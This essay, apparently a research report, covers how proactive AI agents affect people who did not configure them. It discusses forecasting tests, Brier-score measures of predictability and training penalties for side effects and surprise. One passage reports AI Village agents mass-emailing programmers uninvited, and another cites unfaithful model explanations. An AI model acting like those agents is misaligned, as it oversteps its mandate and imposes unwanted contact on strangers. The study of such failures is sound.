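Domestic workers are in a similar position in their employers' homes. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of such workers in Britain, found that experiencing opaque surveillance at work made them more careful with devices in their own homes, where they managed the settings themselves and tried to protect relatives and bystanders. One had placed a camera in a parent's home so that it didn't overlook private rooms or the neighbour's property. People who have lived or worked around devices they didn't control may be more considerate of others when they set up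 their own.

### When predictability is not enough

An agent can also leave outsiders with fewer choices, even if they know exactly what it will do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other people to organise their own work.

They measure a bystander's influence by how much their actions affect what happens later. In information theory, this is the *mutual information* between the actions and the later state of the world, measured in bits. Suppose four rooms are free and Aisha picks one at random. Each choice leads to a different result, so her influence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Marta's assistant has already reserved three of the rooms, three of Aisha's four choices lead to the same result, no room, and her influence falls to 0.81 bits. If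 it has reserved all four, her choice makes no difference and her influence is zero.

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence in small grid worlds, where boxes could block people's way. They compared the bystander's influence under these assistants with the bystander's influence under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

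The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas Aisha could start booking rooms earlier. The grid worlds are also far simpler than an office, so the percentages don't apply to real assistants. Even so, notice alone may not satisfy Aisha, because if the assistant reserves the same three rooms every Monday, she can predict this perfectly and still have nowhere to meet.

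### Recipients with no settings

Someone who receives an agent's email may have no connection with the person who set it up. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received an unrequested thank-you message from an AI agent and was furious. The programmer Simon Willison traced the message to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several agents computers, a group chat and a broad goal. The goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness."

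According to AI Village's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. After two other recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents started designing an opt-in system. Gizmodo reported that Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience".

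AI Village shows its agents' screens to the public, but that didn't help Pike, who had no reason to be watching. The goal was so vague that even Sage had little basis for predicting who would get an email. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists it as a failure when users can't tell what an agent plans to do, can't easily pause it or can't undo what it did. Someone who only receives an agent's email normally can't do any of these things.

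Recipients may not know whom to complain to. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly configured agent that monitors prices sends another company's service millions of queries an hour. The company sees the traffic but can't identify the account behind it. One way to trace such an agent is to place a distinctive marker in the material it reads. The agent then passes the marker on to the company that runs its model. This method helps when an agent sends millions of queries, but it is a lot of work for one annoying email.

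*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) searched 63 public papers and documents about agents for ways to challenge an agent's action. Thirty of them clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed, and that one was about AI in general. The products may have complaint procedures that these documents leave out, and only one person did the main coding. Still, people who design agents evidently know that outsiders exist but seldom write down what they can do.

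### Telling people what the agent may do

The simplest remedy is for every invitation from Marta's assistant to state her rule for moving meetings and tell people to write to her if they object. Aisha would then know the assistant's limits and who is responsible, without learning the details of Marta's instructions or Jonas's treatment.

Telling people what an agent *may* do is different from telling them what it has done. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner tested an app with shared controls and activity notifications in seven households for a month. Such a notification can tell someone who did not set up the system that the heating has turned off, but not when it might turn off again. According to *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), Zeng and Roesner also found that people wanted controls on changes to the configuration, so notice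 of new settings may matter as much as notice of what the devices do.

A notice about an agent has to reach people and be true. Team Agent was supposed to start conversations only with people who had agreed to this, but one participant couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing. Qadri and colleagues suggest that whether such a safeguard works can depend on how an administrator sets up and explains the list of people who have agreed. Another participant said that when they told the agent to respond less, it agreed, but they had no idea where it had stored the instruction. A notice based on such a promise could soon be wrong, so it is safer to announce only limits that software enforces.

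A notice also can't warn a stranger about the first message, because it arrives with that message. Pike could have avoided a surprise only if he had already known how agents generally treat strangers.

### What common defaults cost

If agents in every team, and preferably every company, had the same default limits, outsiders could use what they learned about one agent to predict what another would do. One such limit might be that an agent never sends an unrequested first message to a stranger.

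Suppose Aisha deals with 12 teams, and each team's assistant has five yes-or-no settings that affect her. Without common defaults, she would have to know 60 settings to predict what all the assistants will do. If the assistants share defaults and each team changes one, she has to know five defaults and 12 exceptions. If each assistant's notice also states its exception, she only has to remember the five defaults.

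A common personality fits the person who configures the agent less well. Qadri and colleagues found that teams wanted opposite things from Team Agent's personality, so any common one would have annoyed some of them. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member trusted it more because it was sociable. A participant from another team never wanted it to act human or praise them.

Google's fixed rule about private conversations had a similar drawback. It protected people who confided in the agent, but it also prevented the agent from using what they said when it worked with the group. Some participants wanted the agent to do this without repeating what it had heard, as a good program manager does. The alternative was to trust the agent's discretion, which participants were reluctant to do. When one agent shared its memory across several chats, people worried that it would reveal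 a small group's discussion to a channel of 1,500.

The earlier numbers allow a rough estimate of what the calendar assistant's team would lose under a common default that requires a day's notice. Suppose the assistant finds 50 clashes a year, is 97% sure each time that the team wants a move, and has nobody to ask. Each move is then worth 0.85 to the team. If the default stops the assistant from resolving five late clashes, the team loses 4.25. If it also reduces the harm to Aisha from surprise by 0.1 for each of the other 45 moves, she gains 4.5. The default is therefore barely worthwhile if she is the only outsider, but four outsiders like her would gain 18 in total.

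But Marta chooses the settings, and her team bears the loss while Aisha and the other outsiders get the benefit. She may well switch the default off without meaning any harm, because she never sees what they gain from it. This is a good reason for the company, or the agent's vendor, to set a few defaults that individual teams can't change.

Such fixed limits should apply only to actions that affect outsiders. Aisha doesn't need all 12 assistants to have the same sense of humour, and a team can choose its own assistant's personality in its own chat. Messages to strangers, changes to other people's calendars and file sharing are better candidates for fixed limits. Even there, if a default fixed early is a poor one, every team will have it and will have less chance to discover a better one. Qadri and colleagues want researchers to try many different designs, since nobody yet knows which suit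 teams best. A company could meanwhile fix the limits that protect outsiders and let teams experiment with the rest.

### Consent by the group

Asking the whole group before an agent joins gives people who did not set it up a say they rarely have in a smart home. Qadri and colleagues recommend that an agent join a team only if the team consents, not because of an order from above. People who felt they had a choice were more patient with Team Agent's mistakes. Members of one team saw the agent as their own experiment, and one member compared it to a puppy they didn't trust yet.

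A signature doesn't guarantee this feeling. Every member had signed the consent agreement, yet one participant said the agent had been "thrust upon us". People may sign because their manager wants the agent, or because they don't want to be the only one to refuse. If eight colleagues decide independently and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight agree is 43%. A team that requires unanimity will therefore often go without an agent, or pressure whoever hasn't signed.

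Asking about each ability separately makes it easier to refuse. Jonas can refuse private messages from the assistant without taking them away from anyone else, which was the idea behind Team Agent's list. This doesn't work for a shared meeting, since the assistant can't move it for seven people but not the eighth. For such actions, the group has to agree on one rule, and it should probably ask people like Aisha, who attend the meetings but don't belong to the team. No vote can include every stranger an agent might email, so strangers still depend on the fixed defaults.

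### Autonomy earned step by step

Several participants in Google's study thought an agent should earn its freedom, as a new employee does. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said of Team Agent. Another participant's team gave it only low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chats, where members could correct its mistakes. This also protects outsiders, because the agent makes its early mistakes in front of people who know what it is and can stop it.

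It is hard to tell when the agent has earned more responsibility. One participant remarked that it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rare in a person. Good work on bugs is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted with invitations. User ratings may not be much better evidence. The students rated Alex Ivy as more helpful when it said more, so a team that used such ratings to decide when to give its agent more responsibility might be rewarding it for talking more.

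Each promotion also changes what the agent may do, and outsiders haven't seen the record that justified it. Aisha sees only that her calendar has started changing. Marta should therefore tell everyone affected about the new permission before it begins, and let the assistant start with meetings that only her own team attends.

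## How to measure whether people can predict an agent

Marta can publish the rules her assistant follows, but she won't know whether they help until someone asks Aisha to predict what the assistant will do and checks her predictions. Most of what this test needs already exists. Roboticists have defined predictability mathematically, and researchers who study language models have run many forecasting tests, though mostly on models that only answer questions.

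### A robot reaching for a cup

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility mathematically. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Their formula for predictability assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for a whole movement, and C(ξ) for its cost as the observer sees it, such as the length of the path. Then

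predictability(ξ) = e^(−C(ξ)),

where e is about 2.718. The cheapest movement has the highest score.

For legibility, let G be the robot's actual goal and P(G | ξ up to t) the probability that the observer gives to G after watching until time t. The movement ends at time T, and f(t) is a weight that is larger for earlier moments. Then

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to T. This is the observer's average confidence in the right goal, with early confidence counting most. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the same formula.

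The observer's probabilities come from Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, which treats all goals as equally likely at the start and considers only the shortest way to finish, the probability of a goal is proportional to e^(−extra length). The extra length is how much longer the route through the hand's present position is than the shortest route from the start. A goal therefore becomes less likely when the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it.

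Suppose a red cup and a green cup stand 20 cm apart, on a line 40 cm in front of a robot's hand. The hand starts opposite the midpoint between them, and the robot's goal is the green cup on the right. Each 5 cm of path adds a penalty of one unit. The hand can go straight to the cup, or first swing out to a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward.

| | Straight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of green, 10 cm forward | 0.58 | 0.72 |
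| Probability of green, 20 cm forward | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Probability of green, 30 cm forward | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Legibility, weighting the three moments 3, 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Predictability, relative to the straight path | 1 | 0.42 |

An observer who doesn't know which cup the robot wants can tell sooner from the wide path, so that path is more legible. An observer who does know expects the straight path. The wide path is 4.4 cm longer, which makes it less than half as predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. Exaggerating the movement helps only up to a limit, beyond which *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot wanted.

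These definitions need some changes to fit a calendar assistant. A robot's hand takes time to reach a cup, so people can infer its goal while it moves, whereas a calendar entry changes at once. To be legible, the assistant has to add a visible step before the change, for example by holding a free hour on Thursday under the label "possible new time for budget review".

The formula for predictability also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal, which Aisha often doesn't. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is trying to resolve clashes, and an 80% chance that it will move the review if so. Ignoring other reasons it might move the review, her forecast is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Marta knows the goal, so if she shares Aisha's view of how the assistant works, her forecast is 80%.

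It is also hard to know what each observer considers efficient, which *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) calls a key challenge. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines predictability more generally, as the average log-likelihood of each step of a movement given the goal and the situation. Researchers could in principle ask people for these probabilities without assuming what they consider efficient.

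### Forecasting a model's answers

*Simulatability* is how well somebody can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In *forward simulation*, the forecaster sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the forecaster sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Aisha's situation resembles counterfactual simulation, since she has seen the assistant move one meeting and wonders what it will do with a slightly different one.

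Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. They scored each explanation in two ways:

precision = share of inferred answers that match the model's actual answers

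generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions for which people could infer an answer

The explanation "all birds can fly" applies to more questions than "eagles can fly", so it has higher generality. But it would lead people to predict that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If the model answers "no", the explanation loses precision, even though the answer is correct.

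On yes-or-no questions about facts, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it easier to predict.

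The 80% leaves out about four in ten of the related questions, which annotators set aside because the explanation didn't imply an answer. People could therefore probably predict less of the models' overall behaviour than the figure suggests. The method also needed each question to have a single correct answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends it to longer texts by checking whether the output falls within the range a person would expect. Tests of agents need to allow a similar range, because Aisha wants to know whether her meeting will move and hardly cares how the new invitation is worded.

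A more recent experiment suggests that explanations raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 forecasts in each phase, that is 14 more correct answers, which could be chance. When the variation changed an assumption in the original question, people were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

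The volunteers thought they knew much better what GPT-4 would do, but they were wrong nearly as often. Asking people how well they understand an agent is therefore a poor substitute for having them predict what it will do.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger benefits, but their forecasters were language models. Eighteen newer models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five models then predicted the answers for patients who differed in one or two details. To compare results from easy and hard tasks, the researchers calculated

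normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 0.33. The actual gains were between 0.11 and 0.37. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five forecasters to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it made the car swerve.

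A forecaster may also predict a model well without knowing anything about that particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that earlier studies of models' self-descriptions lacked a baseline, such as a forecast from other models' behaviour or from a generic description of an AI assistant. It concludes that models have a theory of how AI behaves in general and no real model of themselves. Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic because they found that a model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The findings may differ because Mayne and colleagues studied explanations of single answers, which are easier to give than descriptions of one's behaviour in general. Either way, Aisha may predict the team's assistant fairly well just because she has used others, so a good test has to separate this general knowledge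 from what she knows about Marta's assistant in particular.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. Working out the objective was much harder than applying it. When the algorithm had the three properties that the study recommends (available, compact and aligned), 61% of participants reached a highly or completely matching mental model, compared with less than 1% otherwise. This is good evidence for publishing an assistant's rules. But 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the real objective. They might do much worse in new situations, so a forecasting test should include unfamiliar ones.

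### What people conclude from a few examples

Outsiders usually learn about an agent from the few actions they happen to encounter. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from such examples. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

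The way people generalise can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who tries both may use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics. The second model can answer everything the first can, but it will make more mistakes on the questions that person gives it. Jonas may likewise trust the assistant too much if he watches it resolve a clash between internal meetings and assumes that it can also handle a client.

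Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's expectations. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, and worst when a person would use a model only if 99% sure it would be right. In the second case, though, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations also came from a small language model trained on the survey, so the ranking is weaker evidence than people's judgements in the survey.

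People also expect an AI to choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 Americans to make choices about money and then predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accurate predictions. One choice was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Participants cooperated 57% of the time and expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but the AI, GPT-4o, did so only 10% of the time. Participants with 100 tokens to share gave away 27 on average and expected the AI to give 32, but it gave 49.

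Individuals also projected their own tastes onto the AI. A participant who gave away ten more tokens than another expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Experience with AI made no detectable difference to accuracy. GPT-4o is an old model and had to answer without reasoning first, so current models may behave more as people expect. But projection may well persist, because two people with different tastes will still expect different things from the same model.

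Projection complicates any comparison between people who set up an agent and people who didn't. If Marta dislikes clashes and has told the assistant to avoid them, she could predict it well just by asking herself what she would do. Her advantage over Aisha would then come partly from her tastes, not only from knowing the settings. Researchers can check for this by also asking each forecaster what they would *want* the agent to do.

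### A proposed test for proactive agents

In a forecasting test for proactive agents, forecasters have to predict whether the agent will act at all. This design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented to show how the scoring works. It borrows from *ConSim* (2025), in which forecasters read a description of the task, see examples of the model's behaviour, and then predict its behaviour in new cases.

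1. Researchers collect 100 moments at which the assistant checked the team's calendar and messages. They include the many moments at which it did nothing, since otherwise forecasters could guess that something always happens.
2. They write a description of each situation that stops just before the assistant's decision.
3. Configurers and outsiders read the same descriptions. Marta may use her knowledge of the settings, while Aisha has only the changes she has seen and any notice the team has published.
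4. Each person gives the probabilities that the assistant will do nothing, notify somebody, ask permission or act. The four must add up to 100%.
5. Researchers compare the forecasts with the furthest step the assistant took before anybody replied. Nobody learns the results until the end, so that the test measures what people already knew.

The most important question for Aisha is whether the assistant will act. Suppose it acts in 10 of the 100 situations. Somebody who always answers "it will not" is right 90% of the time but can't tell the 10 situations from the other 90. People with no insight into the assistant can therefore score high on simple accuracy.

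The *Brier score* avoids this by using the probabilities. Let f be the forecast that the assistant will act, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = average of (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. People also get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A constant forecast of 10% scores (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09. This is the best that anyone can do without telling the situations apart, so it makes a good zero point:

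skill = 1 − Brier score / 0.09.

| Forecaster | Forecast when the assistant acts | Forecast when it doesn't | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.100 | −0.11 |
| Always says 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 |
| Outsiders | 40% | 10% | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Configurers | 70% | 10% | 0.018 | 0.8 |

The 0.3 gap between configurers and outsiders measures how much harder the assistant is to predict for people who didn't set it up, and the team can try to reduce it. If Marta publishes her rule and a second group of outsiders reaches 0.7 on the same situations, publishing it has probably removed most of the disadvantage.

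A report should give both groups' skill as well as the gap between them. If configurers and outsiders both had a skill of 0.1, the gap would be zero even though neither group could predict the assistant well. Publishing the settings wouldn't help then, because even the people who chose them would be poor at predicting what the assistant will do. Configurers may well do badly. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users of AI agents often didn't know what to expect when they sent an instruction, and hesitated in case the agent did too much. The study calls this "prompt gambling".

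Low skill can also come from randomness in the agent, which may act differently in identical situations. Suppose the assistant acts half the time in 20 situations and never in the other 80. It still acts in about 10 cases out of 100, but a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would have an expected Brier score of 0.05, and so a skill of only 0.44. Researchers can measure this upper limit on skill by running the agent several times on a copy of each situation. If configurers are already close to the limit, their skill can't rise much unless the agent becomes more consistent.

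A third group of forecasters, who know only that the office uses an AI assistant, would provide the baseline that *Strangers to Themselves* recommends. If their skill is 0.4, most of the outsiders' skill of 0.5 comes from general knowledge about AI.

A hundred situations are too few for precise results when the assistant acts in only ten. If configurers had forecast 10% instead of 70% in one of those ten, their skill would fall from 0.8 to 0.72. A serious test would need several hundred situations, though each person could forecast just a few dozen of them. Researchers should repeat the test after every major update, because people's forecasts may still fit the old version.

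The forecasts for all four outcomes need a score that adds up the squared error for each outcome. If Aisha gives 40% to nothing, 30% to a notice, 20% to a question and 10% to an action, and the assistant asks a question, her score is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.90. But if she confidently expects the assistant to do nothing, she gets the same penalty whether it sends a harmless notice or moves her meeting. The score for "acts or not" should therefore be reported separately, as should the results for situations in which the assistant could change an outsider's plans.

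### Why predictability needs a second number

An agent that never acts is perfectly predictable. Anyone who forecasts a 0% chance that it will act gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and the skill score is undefined because the constant forecast also scores 0. A company that published only Brier scores could therefore improve them by making its agent useless, or by making it act every time, however much trouble that caused.

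Evaluations should therefore report predictability alongside a measure of helpfulness, such as HALO's judgements of which help is wanted. Suppose the team would want an action in 12 of 100 situations. As before, a wanted action scores 1 and an unwanted one scores −4.

| Assistant | Wanted actions | Unwanted actions | Value to the team | Outsiders' Brier score | Outsiders' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
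| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Follows a published rule | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.8 |
| Judges each case | 11 | 1 | 7 | 0.084 | 0.2 |

The assistant that never acts has the best Brier score, and the one that judges each case has the most value to the team. Reporting both numbers shows that following the rule gives the team 1 unit less value than judging each case, but makes the assistant much easier for outsiders to predict. If surprise subtracts 0.1 units from the value of each of the flexible assistant's 12 actions, and actions under the published rule surprise nobody, the flexible assistant is worth 5.8 and the rule-following one 6. If surprise subtracts only 0.05 per action, the flexible assistant is better, at 6.4. A single combined score would hide how much the choice depends on the size of this deduction, which the people affected may judge differently from the team.

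### Why simulated outsiders can't replace real ones

Using language models in place of outsiders could save developers the time and money needed to collect hundreds of forecasts, but the evidence that the models' answers match people's is mixed. Hong and Roth found that a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's judgments matched people's about as much as people's matched one another's, but the task was to judge what an explanation logically implied, which is easier to agree on than what a model will do.

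*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) shows how a simulated forecaster can succeed for the wrong reason. Language models acted as forecasters and had to predict how a smaller model would classify texts, for example by the profession of the person described. The smaller model misclassified half of the test texts, so a forecaster who always gave the correct label would score 50%. But without examples or explanations, the simulated forecasters scored above 70% in several tests, so they must have shared at least 40% of the smaller model's mistakes. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly. When the researchers replaced the profession names with labels such as "Class 1", the best explanations were those that simply revealed the hidden names.

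A simulated Aisha could succeed in the same way. She might work out what a sensible assistant would do about each clash, and an assistant built on a similar model might do that. The test would then show that outsiders predict the assistant well, even though the real Aisha was still checking her calendar every morning. Telling the simulator to forget what it knows about AI may not help. In the experiment by Poché and colleagues, explicitly telling the forecasters to imitate the smaller model generally made their predictions worse.

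Simulated people also vary too little. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, objected less often when something went wrong, and often gave more favourable ratings. In a forecasting test, an average over fifty nearly identical simulated outsiders would miss the few real people who have no idea what the agent will do.

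This problem may affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If these speakers also find an agent harder to predict, a test with simulated users is likely to miss it.

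Language models can still help prepare the test, for instance by finding descriptions that give the answer away. But the forecasts should come from people in the same position as those the agent's work will affect. For a calendar assistant, those people are colleagues in other departments who share meetings with the team. For an agent that writes to strangers, the company has to recruit people who have never dealt with it.

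## How to train agents that people can predict

Once developers can measure how well people predict an agent, they can try to make it easier to predict. Researchers first tried this with robots and simulated agents. Their methods subtract a penalty from the value of doing a task well and differ mainly in what they penalise.

### Planning to match expectations

Suppose a robot has to darken a room that is too bright. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan, but people in the room won't expect it, especially if they don't know about the trouble. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, therefore have the robot choose the plan that minimises

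cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan people expect.

The number α sets how much extra cost the robot accepts in order to do what people expect. At zero, it ignores them.

The plan people expect exists only in their heads, so Zhang and colleagues used human labels to estimate how far an agent's plan is from it. Somebody watches a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve and the task they expect next. A statistical model trained on these labels then scores new plans. A plan's *explicability* is the share of its actions that seem to serve some task. Its *predictability* is roughly the share of steps at which the watcher correctly guesses the next task.

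In simulations of a rover that collects boxes, planning for predictability lengthened the average plan only slightly, from 23.1 to 24.6 steps. The team then tested explicability with a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could seem roundabout. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the robot's actions when it planned to match expectations, compared with 77.8% when it only minimised effort. Building the tower was the only task, so the experiment didn't show whether people could predict what the robot would do next.

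An explicable plan can still be hard to predict. In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti and colleagues define an explicable agent as one that follows a plan the observer would find normal, and a predictable agent as one that follows the plan that is easiest to foresee. Aisha might find it equally normal for the assistant to move the budget review or the supplier call, so she can't tell which it will move. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the agent reduces this uncertainty by choosing the next action that leaves the fewest possible continuations in the observer's mental model. For example, if the assistant asks the supplier on Monday to confirm Wednesday's call, people copied on the message can rule out the plan in which the call moves.

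*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) covers these cases by letting an agent's reward depend on what an observer probably believes about the agent, such as which goal it has, as well as on the situation and the action. A self-driving car with such a reward may slow down well before a crossing so that a pedestrian will believe it is going to stop. The agent needs a model of how the observer's belief changes, and the calculation grows so quickly with problem size that larger problems need approximate methods.

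Their framework assumes that the observer sees everything the agent does. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) drops that assumption, which matters for outsiders like Aisha, who sees the calendar but not the team's chat. An assistant that plans as if she had read the chat will overestimate how much she can foresee.

### Penalising irregular behaviour

Another approach needs no model of the observer. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) adds a penalty for randomness, so that in simplified form the agent maximises

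expected reward − k × entropy rate.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is, and the entropy rate is the average uncertainty that each new step adds. If an assistant moves a meeting half the time in the same situation, each decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If it moves the meeting 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always moves the meeting, it is zero. The paper proves that an agent can reach the lowest entropy rate with a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response in the same situation.

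Developers can calculate this penalty without asking anyone what they expect, but regular behaviour helps people predict an agent only if they know the pattern. In the forecasting test, the penalty would raise the highest skill anyone could reach, but it might not raise Aisha's skill.

### Penalising side effects

*Attainable utility preservation* makes an agent cautious about changing which goals it could achieve later. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) because designers often give an agent a slightly wrong goal. If the agent stays able to achieve other goals, it will probably stay able to achieve the right one too.

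The designer chooses some auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could still achieve goal i after action a. Then, as Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the method, the agent maximises

reward for a − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(wait)).

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to find Aisha a free hour on Thursday, finish the budget on time and get the large meeting room on Wednesday. If the assistant waits, the attainable value of each goal is 10. If it moves the budget review, the values become 4, 10 and 13. The sizes of the changes add up to 9. Dividing by 30, the total value if it waits, gives 0.3, and the penalty is λ times that. If the move itself is worth 1, the assistant makes it when λ is 2, because 1 − 0.6 is above zero, and waits when λ is 4, because 1 − 1.2 is below zero. The improved chance of getting the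 room counts against the move just as a loss would. Penalising changes in both directions removes some of the agent's incentive to gain or protect particular abilities.

The choice of auxiliary goals may matter less than one would expect. In small grid worlds, agents behaved cautiously and still did their jobs even when the auxiliary goals were random, according to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

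Overman and Bayati adapt the penalty to agents built on language models, for which nobody can calculate the Q values. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each action the agent proposes, for example on safety or on whether it stays within the task. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious baseline, such as leaving the decision to a person. The method doesn't retrain the agent but filters its choices while it works. It also adjusts λ after every decision:

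new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 after a good one, α is the rate of bad outcomes the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that this update limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes to the target, as long as enough caution would eventually prevent them.

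The adjustment makes the agent safer but can make it harder to predict. If the assistant makes a mistake on Monday, on Tuesday it may refuse a kind of move that it made all last week. Aisha can't see λ, so she may not expect the refusal.

Side effects are also different from surprise. The side-effect penalty for resolving internal clashes is the same whether or not people know that the assistant does this. An odd message that changes nothing incurs almost no penalty, however much it startles the recipient. Still, an agent that changes little has fewer chances to spoil anyone's plans.

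### A penalty for surprise itself

A developer could also penalise surprise directly. The following objective is an illustration, with invented numbers:

value = help − λ × surprise, where surprise = −log₂(probability people gave the action).

The surprise is zero if people were certain of the action, 1 bit if they gave it a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if they gave it 1/8. Suppose moving the review is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and people expect the move with probability 1/8. Waiting then has probability 7/8 and a surprise of 0.19 bits.

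| λ | Probability people gave the move | Value of moving | Value of waiting | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/8 | 0.40 | −0.04 | moves the review |
| 0.5 | 1/8 | −0.50 | −0.10 | waits |
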